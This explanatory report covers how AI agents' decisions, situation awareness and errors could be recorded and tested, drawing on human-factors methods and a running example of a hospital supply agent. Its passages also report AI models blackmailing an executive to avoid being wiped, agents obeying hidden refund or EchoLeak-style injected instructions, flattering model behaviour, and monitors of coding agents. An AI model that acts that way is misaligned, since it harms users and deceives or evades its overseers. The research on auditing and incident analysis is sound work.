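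In all three programs, the stored attributes, tasks and goals were the ones the program used. A reason written by a language model may not match the computation behind its choice, and studies of unfaithful reasoning have found cases where the two differ. Johnson's method of changing the situation and rerunning the decision still works because it doesn't depend on what the system writes about itself.

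### Before, during or after the action

A system could fill in the record before it acts, as it works, or afterwards.

If a model records its reason before it acts, that record can affect the action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested this on a driving model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a manoeuvre. The researchers replaced "turn left" with "turn right" in that text without changing the camera image, the instructions or the model. They found that the text drove the decision that followed.

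That influence can be unwelcome. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) studied driving models trained to write "what if" reasoning about alternative actions. Most of them became more likely to stop or slow down and less likely to carry on as before, and larger models changed more. Training is a stronger intervention than adding a form, so the effect on a hospital agent might be smaller. But a field for recording what would have changed the choice could still make the agent more cautious. An analyst would then be studying a different decision process from the one the hospital used before the form.

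Saving the log and the reasoning text during the work avoids this problem. But reasoning text has no fixed fields, so it may omit the model's confidence or an option the model rejected, and someone has to sort what it does include into the right fields.

A self-report written afterwards can't influence the decision either, and the hospital could wait to request one until something went wrong. By then, however, the model's input may include the outcome. If it shows that the shelves are empty, the model may write that it had been worried about the age of the stock figure. People reconstruct their decisions with hindsight too. It would be better to ask for the report right after the decision, before anyone knows the result, and to keep the question and answer out of the agent's later input so that they don't affect its next decision.

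The most cautious approach would be to save the log and reasoning text during the work and request the remaining fields immediately afterwards. If a hospital wanted the record first, perhaps so a manager could approve large orders, it could rerun a sample of past decisions with and without the form and compare the choices.

### Testing a stated reason by replay

To test a stated reason, an analyst changes one thing, reruns the decision many times and counts how often the choice changes. A single rerun isn't enough, because a language model generates its words partly at random and might have reached a different decision even without the change.

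Suppose the analyst reruns the hospital agent's decision 100 times from the moment the stock figure arrived, and the agent postpones the order 90 times. The analyst then changes only the date of the figure, from three days ago to today, and runs it another 100 times. If the agent now postpones 92 times, the date probably made little difference, which supports the explanation that the model received the date and didn't use it. If the agent instead postpones 60 times with the old date and 95 times with the new one, the analyst would conclude that the model usually took some account of the date, and the original run would look more like an occasional lapse.

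Small differences mean little. When both rates are near 90%, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 100 runs is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.9 × 0.1/100) ≈ 0.042

so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 8 percentage points.

The same procedure tests the last field of the record, where the agent predicted that it would have ordered if the stock had been 20 boxes or fewer. The analyst can change the stock from 40 boxes to 20 and see whether the agent orders.

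*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for experiments of this kind. An analyst can use it to rerun a decision with nothing changed, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or switch to another model. The agent then continues from that point.

One of Shah's examples is a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, and then issues the refund. The payment causes the loss, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. That step is hard to find because when the agent repeats an early, irrelevant step, it also makes all the later decisions again. One of those may come out differently, which makes the early step seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again still clearly affects the outcome, and treats the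 agent as committed after that.

Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. In one artificial test, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The figures in the paper imply that each went wrong 30% of the time when the agent repeated it, so repeating both would give a bad outcome 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The original run had failed, so the two steps together raised the chance of failure from 9% to 100%, or by 0.91. A fair division gives each step the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when the other has already gone wrong:

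½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

This is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit in game theory. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. These were small artificial cases with known answers, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. They show that the calculation works, but not how well it would work on a busy hospital system.

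*CausalFlow* (2026) uses replay to look for a repair. A language model proposes a minimal correction to one step of a failed run, and the agent continues from there. If the run then succeeds, the researchers count that step as responsible for the failure. In the hospital example, the correction might be to look up the stock again because the figure is old.

### Resampling the reasoning

An analyst can apply the same idea to a single sentence of reasoning text. The basic method, called resampling, is to cut the text off just before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the results with continuations that keep the sentence.

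Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find which sentences matter most when a model solves mathematics problems. They chose ten hard problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved 25% to 75% of the time, so that the answer could change. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences, and generated 100 continuations at each sentence.

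Often the model simply wrote the same thing again in different words, which tells an analyst nothing about whether the sentence mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only continuations whose new sentence had a clearly different meaning. They scored the original sentence by the difference between the two sets of final answers:

importance = Σ *P*(*a*) × ln[*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)]

*P*(*a*) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* when the sentence is replaced, and *Q*(*a*) is the share when it is kept. The sum covers all answers. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares are identical. If the hospital agent postponed 90% of the time with a sentence kept and 50% of the time with it replaced, the sentence would score 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

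Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back to reconsider, scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, had ranked the calculation sentences highest.

One problem shows why the two techniques disagree. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed for an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a zero in front. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. If the model had to answer at that point, it would still be wrong, because it hasn't done the conversion yet. For a human-factors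 analyst, that sentence is the decision point, and the arithmetic after it mostly carries out the plan.

The study covered only ten problems. Its method can also make an important idea appear not to matter, because a model that loses the idea in one place may produce it again a few sentences later.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by removing a sentence's meaning repeatedly until it no longer reappeared in the rest of the text. They used a staged scenario in which a model handles company email revealing that an executive plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all leading to blackmail, and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

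Some of the reasoning contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these statements barely changed what the models did, although an analyst filling in the decision record would naturally enter self-preservation as the reason. They were also the easiest to remove, disappearing for good after about one to four attempts. Their importance scores were about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly equivalent to the probability of one of two options shifting from 90% to 88%. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

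This result shows that the most striking reason in the text can have almost no effect on the choice. An investigator who relied on that reason might spend months trying to make the system less concerned about its survival without making it much less likely to blackmail anyone. Macar and colleagues don't conclude that self-preservation played no part, since a motive might influence the model's computation without depending on any particular sentence.

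The same researchers found that inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences taken from other reasoning, had little effect on the models' choices. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. An analyst who writes "but this stock figure is old" into the hospital agent's reasoning and sees no change shouldn't conclude that the figure's age doesn't affect the model's decision.

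A sentence can also predict a choice without causing it. In another experiment, a model decided whether to interview candidates for a computing job. After writing "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified did make a no more likely. In the decision record, "Therefore, the answer is no" belongs under the option chosen, and the remarks about overqualification belong under the reason.

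Resampling takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a piece of reasoning with 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations, so a hospital would probably reserve the method for serious incidents. The interview experiment used less computation per piece of reasoning, with only one continuation per sentence, but it covered 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé. The researchers grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. This shows what usually sways the model but gives less information about any one decision.

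In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep the model's original response fixed, which avoids the randomness of new continuations. They change the prompt and measure how the probability of each token in that response changes. They also train an added component to reproduce the effect of the prompt change inside the model, which helps them find where the change matters. They used the method to study how a suggestion influences a model's reasoning even when the model never acknowledges it. An analyst could apply the first step to the hospital agent by giving it the same recorded reasoning with and without the date in the prompt. If the word "postpone" were just as likely either way, the date probably had little direct effect at that point, though it might still have influenced the earlier reasoning.

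## How could a system record what it knew about its situation?

Postponing the order would have been sensible if the hospital had really had 40 boxes. To explain a mistake like this, an analyst needs to know both what the agent chose and what it thought the situation was. Human-factors specialists have been trying to get this information from people since the 1980s, and most start from a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley.

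### Endsley's three levels

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: noticing (level 1), understanding (level 2) and anticipating (level 3). Her 1995 paper on this model is one of the most cited in ergonomics, according to Stanton, Salmon and Walker's *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*.

Researchers' questions show how the levels differ. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), people managed simulated fuel tanks alongside other tasks. At level 1, a researcher might ask whether a certain pump was on. At level 2, the question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which people could answer only if they knew the state of every pump that affected the tank and how the pumps worked together. At level 3, it might be whether the tank would run dry in the next five minutes.

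A mistake at one level tends to cause mistakes at the levels above it. Someone who thinks a pump is on when it is off will probably misjudge the trend and then make a wrong forecast.

### Freezing a simulation to ask questions

Endsley also devised the best-known test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she explains in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the participant questions about all three levels of situation awareness. The computer saves the true state of the simulation for comparison. Answers only need to be close enough, so an experimenter might accept a speed that is off by 10 miles per hour. Participants are welcome to guess, because people also act on guesses.

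The questions cover everything people need to know for the job, and they come at random times so that no one can prepare. Endsley warns that if experimenters asked only about the most important things, people would learn from the questions where to look when the simulation restarted.

Critics object that freezing disturbs the task. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) lists this as a disadvantage of all such techniques and also mentions doubts about their validity. Endsley tested the objection with six former military fighter pilots, who flew a total of 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no stop. In the rest, they knew there might be one, and half of these missions stopped for two minutes of questions. The pilots shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions. They died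 slightly more often when a stop was possible but didn't happen, though the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.22). Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Later evidence mostly supports Endsley. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which reviews 14 earlier reviews, reports that none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload. However, that count comes from her own analysis, and a freeze could make people think again about their situation without changing their performance. Researchers also cannot freeze a real flight. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, accept that this limits SAGAT outside simulators, and they tested recordings of brain activity as an alternative.

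Another objection is that SAGAT relies on memory. An air traffic controller may not remember an aircraft's altitude because it is always on the screen, and SAGAT would count this as a gap in awareness. Endsley found that people could answer questions for five or six minutes after a freeze without their memories fading, and her later analysis found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory. These findings address forgetting, but not facts that people never memorise because they can look them up.

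An alternative technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the displays on. The experimenter phones the controller during the task, asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher, and times the reply. A controller who already knows should answer faster than one who has to look. In Endsley's analysis, though, SPAM detected the differences researchers expected in only 64% of studies, compared with 85.5% for SAGAT.

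Asking people about a situation afterwards seems to work less well than asking them during it. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared a freeze test, a self-rating questionnaire and an interview about critical incidents during a military planning task. Only the freeze test correlated significantly with how well people planned, and no two of the methods correlated significantly with each other. The study used only one task, but its results are a reason not to replace questions asked at the time with an AI agent's later account of what it knew.

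### Awareness across people and machines

Stanton, Salmon and Walker prefer to study the awareness of a whole system, including its machines. One of their examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In their account, the autopilot disconnected because the aircraft's systems were unaware of its airspeed, and the crew did not know why it had disconnected or which control inputs were needed. An analyst who studied only the pilots' awareness would miss how the problem began.

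On this view, each person or machine has its own picture of the situation. These pictures can differ, but they have to be compatible enough for the work to succeed. Stanton and colleagues call each exchange of information a transaction, whether between two people, a person and a device, or two devices.

In the hospital, a storeroom worker might see that the shelf is nearly empty. The database holds a stock figure of 40 and its date. The model treats the 40 as current, and a manager sees only that the agent has postponed an order. The hospital has the information it needs to avoid running out, but nobody acts on it.

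A record that suits this theory would have to show who or what sent the information at every handover, what arrived, and what the recipient did with it. It would also need evidence from the storeroom worker and the manager, so an AI system could supply only part of the record, however thoroughly it recorded itself.

The same problem can arise between AI agents that share a job. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which discusses emergency medical teams, warns that people can notice the same signs but understand them differently, without anyone realising until their actions conflict. Two agents could both receive the figure 40, and one could treat it as today's stock while the other treated it as Monday's. Comparing the messages they received would not reveal the disagreement.

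Stanton and colleagues also object that Endsley's approach assumes a correct picture to judge someone's awareness against, which many jobs don't have. They don't want to abandon her model, but recommend choosing a theory to fit the problem. Endsley's suits stable tasks with accepted standards, such as following a pilot's checklist. Counting boxes is also such a task. An AGI that ran a whole road network would need the broader kind of record more often.

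### What an AI system could store

A language model's context is its complete input at a given step. The scaffold can record it by saving a copy, called a snapshot, before each call to the model. A single transcript from the end of the run is not enough to show what the model had at each step, because scaffolds often cut or summarise older material to save space. For example, the date of the stock figure might be in the context at step 3 but missing at step 20, when the agent makes its decision.

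Saving every snapshot in full would repeat a lot of text. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The full snapshots would contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens, or about 10 MB of text. Saving only what the scaffold adds or removes at each step would take about 0.4 MB, and software could rebuild any snapshot from those changes.

Snapshots let analysts apply a distinction that Charles Billings discusses in another chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is the best an observer could achieve with the information available, and actual awareness is what the observer has. If the date never reached the model, the attainable awareness was too low. If the date was in the context, the actual awareness fell short of the attainable, and the hospital needs a different model or a clearer way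 of presenting the date.

A snapshot of the model's context shows what information was available, but not what the model used. A context can contain thousands of facts, most of which may not affect a particular decision.

For each important item, the scaffold should also save its source and age. Age is easy to get wrong because a figure can have several dates. If a worker counted the boxes on Monday and the agent looked up the count on Thursday, a log that keeps only the lookup time will make the count seem three days newer than it is.

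The remaining entries are what the agent believed and what it predicted, taken from its reasoning text or from a self-report. For the hospital order, assuming that the date did reach the model, part of the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Stock of 40 boxes |
| Source | Hospital database, through the lookup tool |
| Time of the count | Monday, 9:00 |
| Time of the lookup | Thursday, 9:02 |
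| In the context at the decision | Yes, with the date of the count |
| Stated belief | The hospital has 40 boxes |
| Prediction | Without a delivery, the stock will last until Monday |

The condition "without a delivery" matters because the agent can change the future it is predicting. If it had forecast a shortage on Friday and ordered in time, there would have been no shortage, and the forecast would look wrong. With the condition included, the hospital can check the prediction against its use of supplies. The hospital needs many predictions to judge the agent's confidence. If the agent is well calibrated, about 5 in every 100 predictions it makes with 95% confidence should fail.

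The scaffold can calculate each item's age without showing it to the model. If the scaffold added "this figure is three days old" to the context, the agent might well order the boxes. Adding that note could be a good repair, but the hospital would no longer be recording how the agent behaves without it.

### Questioning a copy of the agent

SAGAT pauses the simulation to question the person being tested, but testing an AI agent doesn't require a pause. The scaffold can save the agent's context, settings and files at a random moment and start a copy of the agent from them. It disconnects the copy's tools so that the copy can't place orders, and adds a question to the end of the copy's context. The original keeps working and never receives the question.

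A copy of a language model starts from the same position as the original if it has the same context and the same files from the scaffold, because the model has no other memory of the task. An AGI that kept learning while it worked would be harder to copy, since its builders would also have to save the internal numbers that learning had changed.

Questioning a copy doesn't interrupt the agent, so analysts could use the method during real work as well as in simulators. They could also ask more questions. The fuel-tank researchers had a bank of 91 questions but could ask only 18 after each trial. An analyst could put all 91 to an AI agent, each to a fresh copy, so that no question revealed the answer to another. Because the snapshots remain available, the analyst could also wait until after an accident to choose which moment to ask about, and then go back to the step at which the agent postponed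 the order.

This last option requires the original model. If the developer has retired it, the analyst could give the snapshot to a newer one, but that would be more like an experiment Endsley mentions. Researchers played videotapes of a nuclear control room to people who had not been running it, and she pointed out that nobody knew how much the awareness of passive viewers differed from that of people doing the job. A newer model might spot the old date immediately, and the analyst would learn little from that about the agent that missed it.

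The analyst also needs the true answers. A simulator's computer has them, but in a working hospital somebody may have to count the boxes.

The hardest problem is that the question may prompt the copy to notice something the original missed. SAGAT blanks the displays so that people have to answer from what they already know. A language model's context serves as both its display and its memory, so blanking it would leave the copy with no information about the task. If the context stays, the copy can look up the answer, as a controller can with SPAM. Timing the reply wouldn't help, because the model does about the same computation for each token whether or not it had used the date before.

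Suppose the analyst goes back to Thursday's decision and puts each of these questions to 100 copies:

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Most common reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | When did someone last count the boxes? | Monday | Monday (97 copies) |
| Understanding | How many boxes does the hospital have now? | About 10 | 40 (88 copies) |
| Anticipating | When will they run out if no delivery comes? | Friday | Monday (90 copies) |

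The agent scored full marks at level 1 and failed at levels 2 and 3, but the level 1 score may overstate its awareness. The date was in the context, and the question about the count directed the copies to it. The original may never have taken the date into account, as its reasoning text suggests. The other two questions don't mention the date, so the answers to them give a better idea of what the agent believed when it acted. It took the count of 40 boxes as current and expected four days of cover when the hospital had one.

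For an AI agent, questions about understanding and anticipation may be more informative than questions about noticing, because they are less likely to point to the missing fact. Even a neutral question can lead a copy of the agent to recheck its figures, particularly if it writes out its reasoning before answering. The analyst could require an immediate answer, but then the copy might get a calculation wrong that the original would have got right.

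As a partial substitute for blanking the displays, an analyst could remove the database's reply from the copy's context and leave in what the agent wrote itself. If the copy could still give the date, the agent must have written it down. If it couldn't, the analyst would learn little, since the original might have used the date without mentioning it.

The analyst can also measure how suggestible the copies are. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, in their chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume, adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms by asking operators whether measurements such as the level in a pressure vessel had drifted. They counted both hits, where an operator reported a real drift, and false alarms, where nothing had drifted. They then combined the two into a measure called *A*′. When the hit rate *H* is at least as high as the false-alarm rate *F*, the standard formula is

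*A*′ = ½ + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / [4*H*(1 − *F*)]

An *A*′ score of 0.5 means the answers are no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the analyst asks copies whether the stock figure is out of date, and 80% say yes when it is. If 60% also say yes when the figure is fresh, *A*′ is only about 0.69, which suggests that the question itself is prompting many of the yeses. If only 10% say yes to a fresh figure, *A*′ is about 0.91. Even then, the score shows only that the copies can recognise an old figure when asked, and the original may not have noticed it without being asked.

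Rerunning the decision with a different date is a better way to find out whether the date affected the original decision than questioning copies of the agent. Questioning copies is more useful for finding out what the agent took to be true, which helps the analyst choose which facts to change. The copies' answers have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and a copy that is suddenly asked about its stock figures may also recognise that it is being tested.

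### Published tests of language models

Researchers have begun to test language models on Endsley's levels. Tang, Chu and colleagues introduced SA-Bench in *Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models* (2024). It covers perception of the environment, comprehension of the situation and projection of the future, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey that describes tests in this area as still emerging. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) uses wargames. In its questions about situation awareness, models must recognise forces and important terrain, work out how they relate, and assess the whole battlefield, including threats. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) applies Endsley's levels to humanoid robots and calls for rigorous tests of them.

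Other tests with similar names measure a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which is what "situational awareness" usually means in AI safety. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) defines five levels of it, from a system recognising that it is an AI to predicting its own behaviour. A model could reach the highest level and still be wrong about the facts of its task, for example by mistaking Monday's stock for Thursday's.

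*AI Awareness* (2025), which covers both meanings, notes that current studies of language models assess the outcomes of situation awareness rather than the internal process of perceiving, comprehending and projecting. A limited search found no published study in which researchers stopped a language-model agent partway through a task, questioned a copy and scored its answers against the true state. Existing tests show what a model can work out about a situation when asked, but not what an agent had worked out by the time it acted, which an analyst would need to know about the hospital order.

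## How could a system record its own errors and near misses?

A good record of one mistake can help an analyst explain it. A hospital group with hundreds of these records would also want to know which kinds of mistake kept recurring, so it would have to sort them into categories. Human-factors specialists have been sorting human errors this way for about 60 years, but they still disagree about how reliable the sorting is, and some think the word "error" does harm.

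### How analysts classify human errors

One widely adapted scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation. It has 19 categories on four levels. If a tired pilot turns the heading knob instead of the speed knob, the slip belongs to the lowest level, unsafe acts. The pilot's tiredness and the similarity of the knobs belong to the next level, preconditions for unsafe acts. If a manager had given the crew too many early flights, that would be unsafe supervision, and if the airline employed too few pilots, that would be an organisational influence.

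The lowest level builds on work by the psychologist James Reason, who divided errors into slips in routine skilled work, mistakes in applying a rule, and mistakes due to incomplete understanding. Deliberate violations form a separate group.

Categories are of little use if two analysts put the same event in different ones. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes of real industrial accidents just after a training workshop and again two weeks later. They found HFACS reliable, and participants agreed slightly more with their own earlier answers than with each other. But the participants worked from a list of causes that someone had already extracted, five for each category, whereas an investigator has to find the causes before classifying them.

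In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues studied something closer to everyday work. Three trained analysts separately classified 1,137 disruptions that observers had noted during 65 trauma cases. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually call that substantial.

Other results are worse. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports low agreement on categories in military air traffic control, both among controllers and among human-factors specialists. A review by Shappell, Wiegmann and a colleague listed three studies as showing that a more detailed military version of HFACS, with 149 codes, is reliable. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed this. Most of the agreement between analysts in those studies was about which codes plainly did not apply.

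If two analysts each choose three of the 149 codes and have none in common, they disagree about six codes and agree about the other 143, so their overall agreement is 96% even though they don't agree on a single cause. By Burnham's count, five of the six studies that specifically examined agreement between analysts found HFACS unreliable. In October 2015 the US Air Force stopped coding some of its less serious ground accidents for this reason.

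HFACS seems to work reasonably well when trained people use its broad categories, and poorly when they choose among many narrow ones. An AI system that assigned the codes itself might be more consistent, but it could also make the same misjudgement every time. It would be safer to store the facts behind each code so that someone else can classify the event again.

### A framework for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, adapts this approach to agents. It defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. Analysts can also apply the framework to hazards, including near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines hazards as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

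The framework divides causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same across uses. Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task.

| Kind | Where the problem lies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data | False, poisoned or sensitive data; material that helps misuse; gaps |
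| System | Feedback in training | Rewards the wrong goal or the wrong trade-off; someone has poisoned it |
| System | Learning method | The model memorises private data, forgets something crucial, draws unwanted inferences, or learns the wrong goal or a fragile skill |
| System | Developer's standing instructions | Too vague, or encourage unwanted behaviour |
| System | Scaffold | Doesn't work as intended, or works badly |
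| Contextual | Information | Missing, inaccessible, false, outdated or vague; contains sensitive data or malicious instructions |
| Contextual | Tools | Unavailable, faulty, insecure, too powerful for the task, or hard for the agent to monitor |
| Contextual | Task | Unclear or conflicting instructions; tight limits on time, text or other resources |
| Cognitive | Observation | Expects the wrong information, misses what is relevant, attends to what is irrelevant, or has too much to process |
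| Cognitive | Understanding | Misinterprets information, or draws conclusions from too little of it, from misleading information or from a wrong assumption |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | Misreads what people want, chooses the wrong goal or loses track of it, makes an impossible plan, ignores alternatives or compares them badly |
| Cognitive | Action execution | Fails to act, acts incorrectly, or doesn't respond to error messages |

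A single system factor can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. A contextual factor can come and go. For example, a customer-support agent might usually give good advice but give generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from looking up the customer's order history.

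System and contextual factors cause cognitive errors, which come last in the chain. The paper's example is a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan to write a duplicate (observation), or fail to realise that subscriptions require repeated billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or write the right code but leave out failure handling (action execution). Observation and understanding overlap with Endsley's two lowest levels of situation awareness.

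The four possible explanations of the postponed hospital order fit different parts of the framework. A database that returns a number without its date is a contextual factor, and a scaffold that drops the date is a system factor. If the model received the date but didn't use it, it made an error of observation. If it considered the date but wrongly assumed that somebody had restocked the shelves, it made an error of understanding.

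The categories can overlap. For example, a badly designed reward in training is part of the system, but it also expresses a goal that comes from the task. The framework lets analysts choose whichever category best helps them find a repair. This is sensible for one incident but could make counts across many incidents hard to compare. The paper doesn't test whether independent analysts would choose the same categories.

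It also sets out what information would help to identify each kind of cause:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions | Yes | No | No |
| User's instructions, and outside information given to the model | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of the scaffold's components | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning text; replies and actions; times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
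| System documents, change logs, and artifacts such as scaffold code | Yes | No | No |
| Exact version and settings; access to the model (both mainly for reconstructing the incident) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each tool's identity, version, functions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

Some of the "no" answers are too strict. Outside information helps to identify cognitive errors as well as contextual factors. For example, an analyst can discover that the hospital agent overlooked a date only by comparing the outside information it received with its reasoning text and actions.

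The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. A malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, the paper identifies a system factor (the scaffold stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output) and a contextual factor (Copilot could access an inbox that outsiders could email).

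The cognitive error remains unclear. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first would call for a better way of marking who wrote what, while the second would suggest a problem with training. To tell which happened, investigators would need the full activity log, the reasoning text, and documents describing Copilot's defences before and after the repair, none of which was public.

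Investigators still have no standard way to get this kind of information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which gathers the views of 23 experts, notes that no reporting standard is specific to security incidents involving AI agents, although the EU's AI Act already requires reports of some serious AI incidents.

### The objection to the word "error"

In the Second World War, pilots of the B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. The two switches were identical and next to each other. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist, put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other. After this and similar work on cockpit controls, such "pilot errors" almost disappeared.

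Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) tell this story in *State of science*, a review of what the field has learned about human error. They accept that error categories have helped people learn from accidents and design better equipment, but they object that investigators often stop once they have found an error. The investigators then recommend more training or another rule, and leave the identical switches in place. James Reason compared this to swatting mosquitoes instead of draining the swamp.

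People also tend to apply the label to whoever acted last. Pilots and drivers work under detailed procedures, so it is easy to spot when they depart from them. A manager who decides not to hire more staff is making a trade-off within a budget, often years before the accident, and nobody may have written down the reasons. Hindsight makes the last person's mistake look even more obvious.

All of this could happen to AI agents. Once an investigator writes "the model overlooked the date", the natural remedy is to retrain the model or add a line to its instructions. The hospital might then have another shortage because the storeroom still counts its stock too rarely.

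A record can make this less likely if it captures the agent's surroundings as carefully as its mistake. Suppose an investigation of the hospital order also found the following:

| HFACS level | What happened | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The agent treated Monday's stock as Thursday's | Log, reasoning text |
| Preconditions | The agent's instructions didn't mention the age of figures, and it had a limit of five tool calls, too few to check every item | Instructions, tool replies, settings of the run |
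| Supervision | A manager had 200 decisions to review that morning and saw only the word "postponed" | Log of the review screen |
| Organisational influences | The hospital had cut stock counts from daily to weekly | Management records, interviews |

The scaffold can save the evidence for the first two rows automatically. The third row requires the hospital to also log its supervisors' work, including how many decisions they had to check and how much time they had. The agent can't access the evidence for the fourth, but it could at least record when each count took place and which version of the hospital's procedures applied.

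Read and colleagues argue that accidents can happen even when everyone performs normally, and that none of the error methods they reviewed, including HFACS, analyzes the system as a whole. For example, the storeroom worker may have counted on schedule, the database may have returned its latest figure, and the manager may have reviewed what the screen showed. A recorder that saved data only after somebody made an error would miss much of this, so analysts also need records of ordinary days when the same arrangement happened to work.

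### What could trigger an error record

The simplest trigger is a failed tool call. The scaffold opens a record when a tool returns an error message or doesn't respond. This would catch the customer-support agent that couldn't look up an order history, even if its generic advice looked normal. It would miss the hospital agent's mistake, because the database returned a number without an error.

Comparing the agent's predictions with later data would have caught that mistake early. The hospital had 40 boxes on Monday, so with no delivery it should have had 30 on Tuesday. A database check on Tuesday would still have returned 40, because nobody had recounted. A scaffold that compared the two numbers would have opened a record at once. An order placed on Tuesday would have arrived on Thursday, a day before the boxes ran out.

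Reversals are another sign of error, for example when an agent cancels an order it has just placed or writes in its reasoning text that an earlier step was wrong. A log can preserve both the original step and the correction, whereas a person who silently corrects a mistake leaves no record of it. Many reversals are reasonable responses to new information, though, so the scaffold should check whether any arrived between the two steps.

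A person's correction of an agent can also trigger a record. If a storeroom worker notices the nearly empty shelf and orders more boxes by hand, the agent's mistake becomes a near miss. The record should include what the worker noticed and when, because that prevented the shortage. This trigger works only when people can see the problem, and the manager who saw only "postponed" could not see anything to correct.

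Users may react to a mistake without correcting it. OpenAI had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened. The conversations they found were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. A worsening mood is useful for choosing which conversations to read, but users get annoyed for many reasons and may be happy with a wrong answer.

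A separate monitor can look for mistakes that neither the agent nor its users notice. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It reads the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. It looks for conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, so it might miss an agent that was trying to do its job but used an old stock figure.

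OpenAI also sends alerts to customers whose software uses its models. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, an alert identifies the affected request and gives a category of concern, but it includes no transcript and its explanation can be blank. A notice that the system has paused a request doesn't confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone has undone its earlier actions. A customer that kept no log of its own would have little to investigate.

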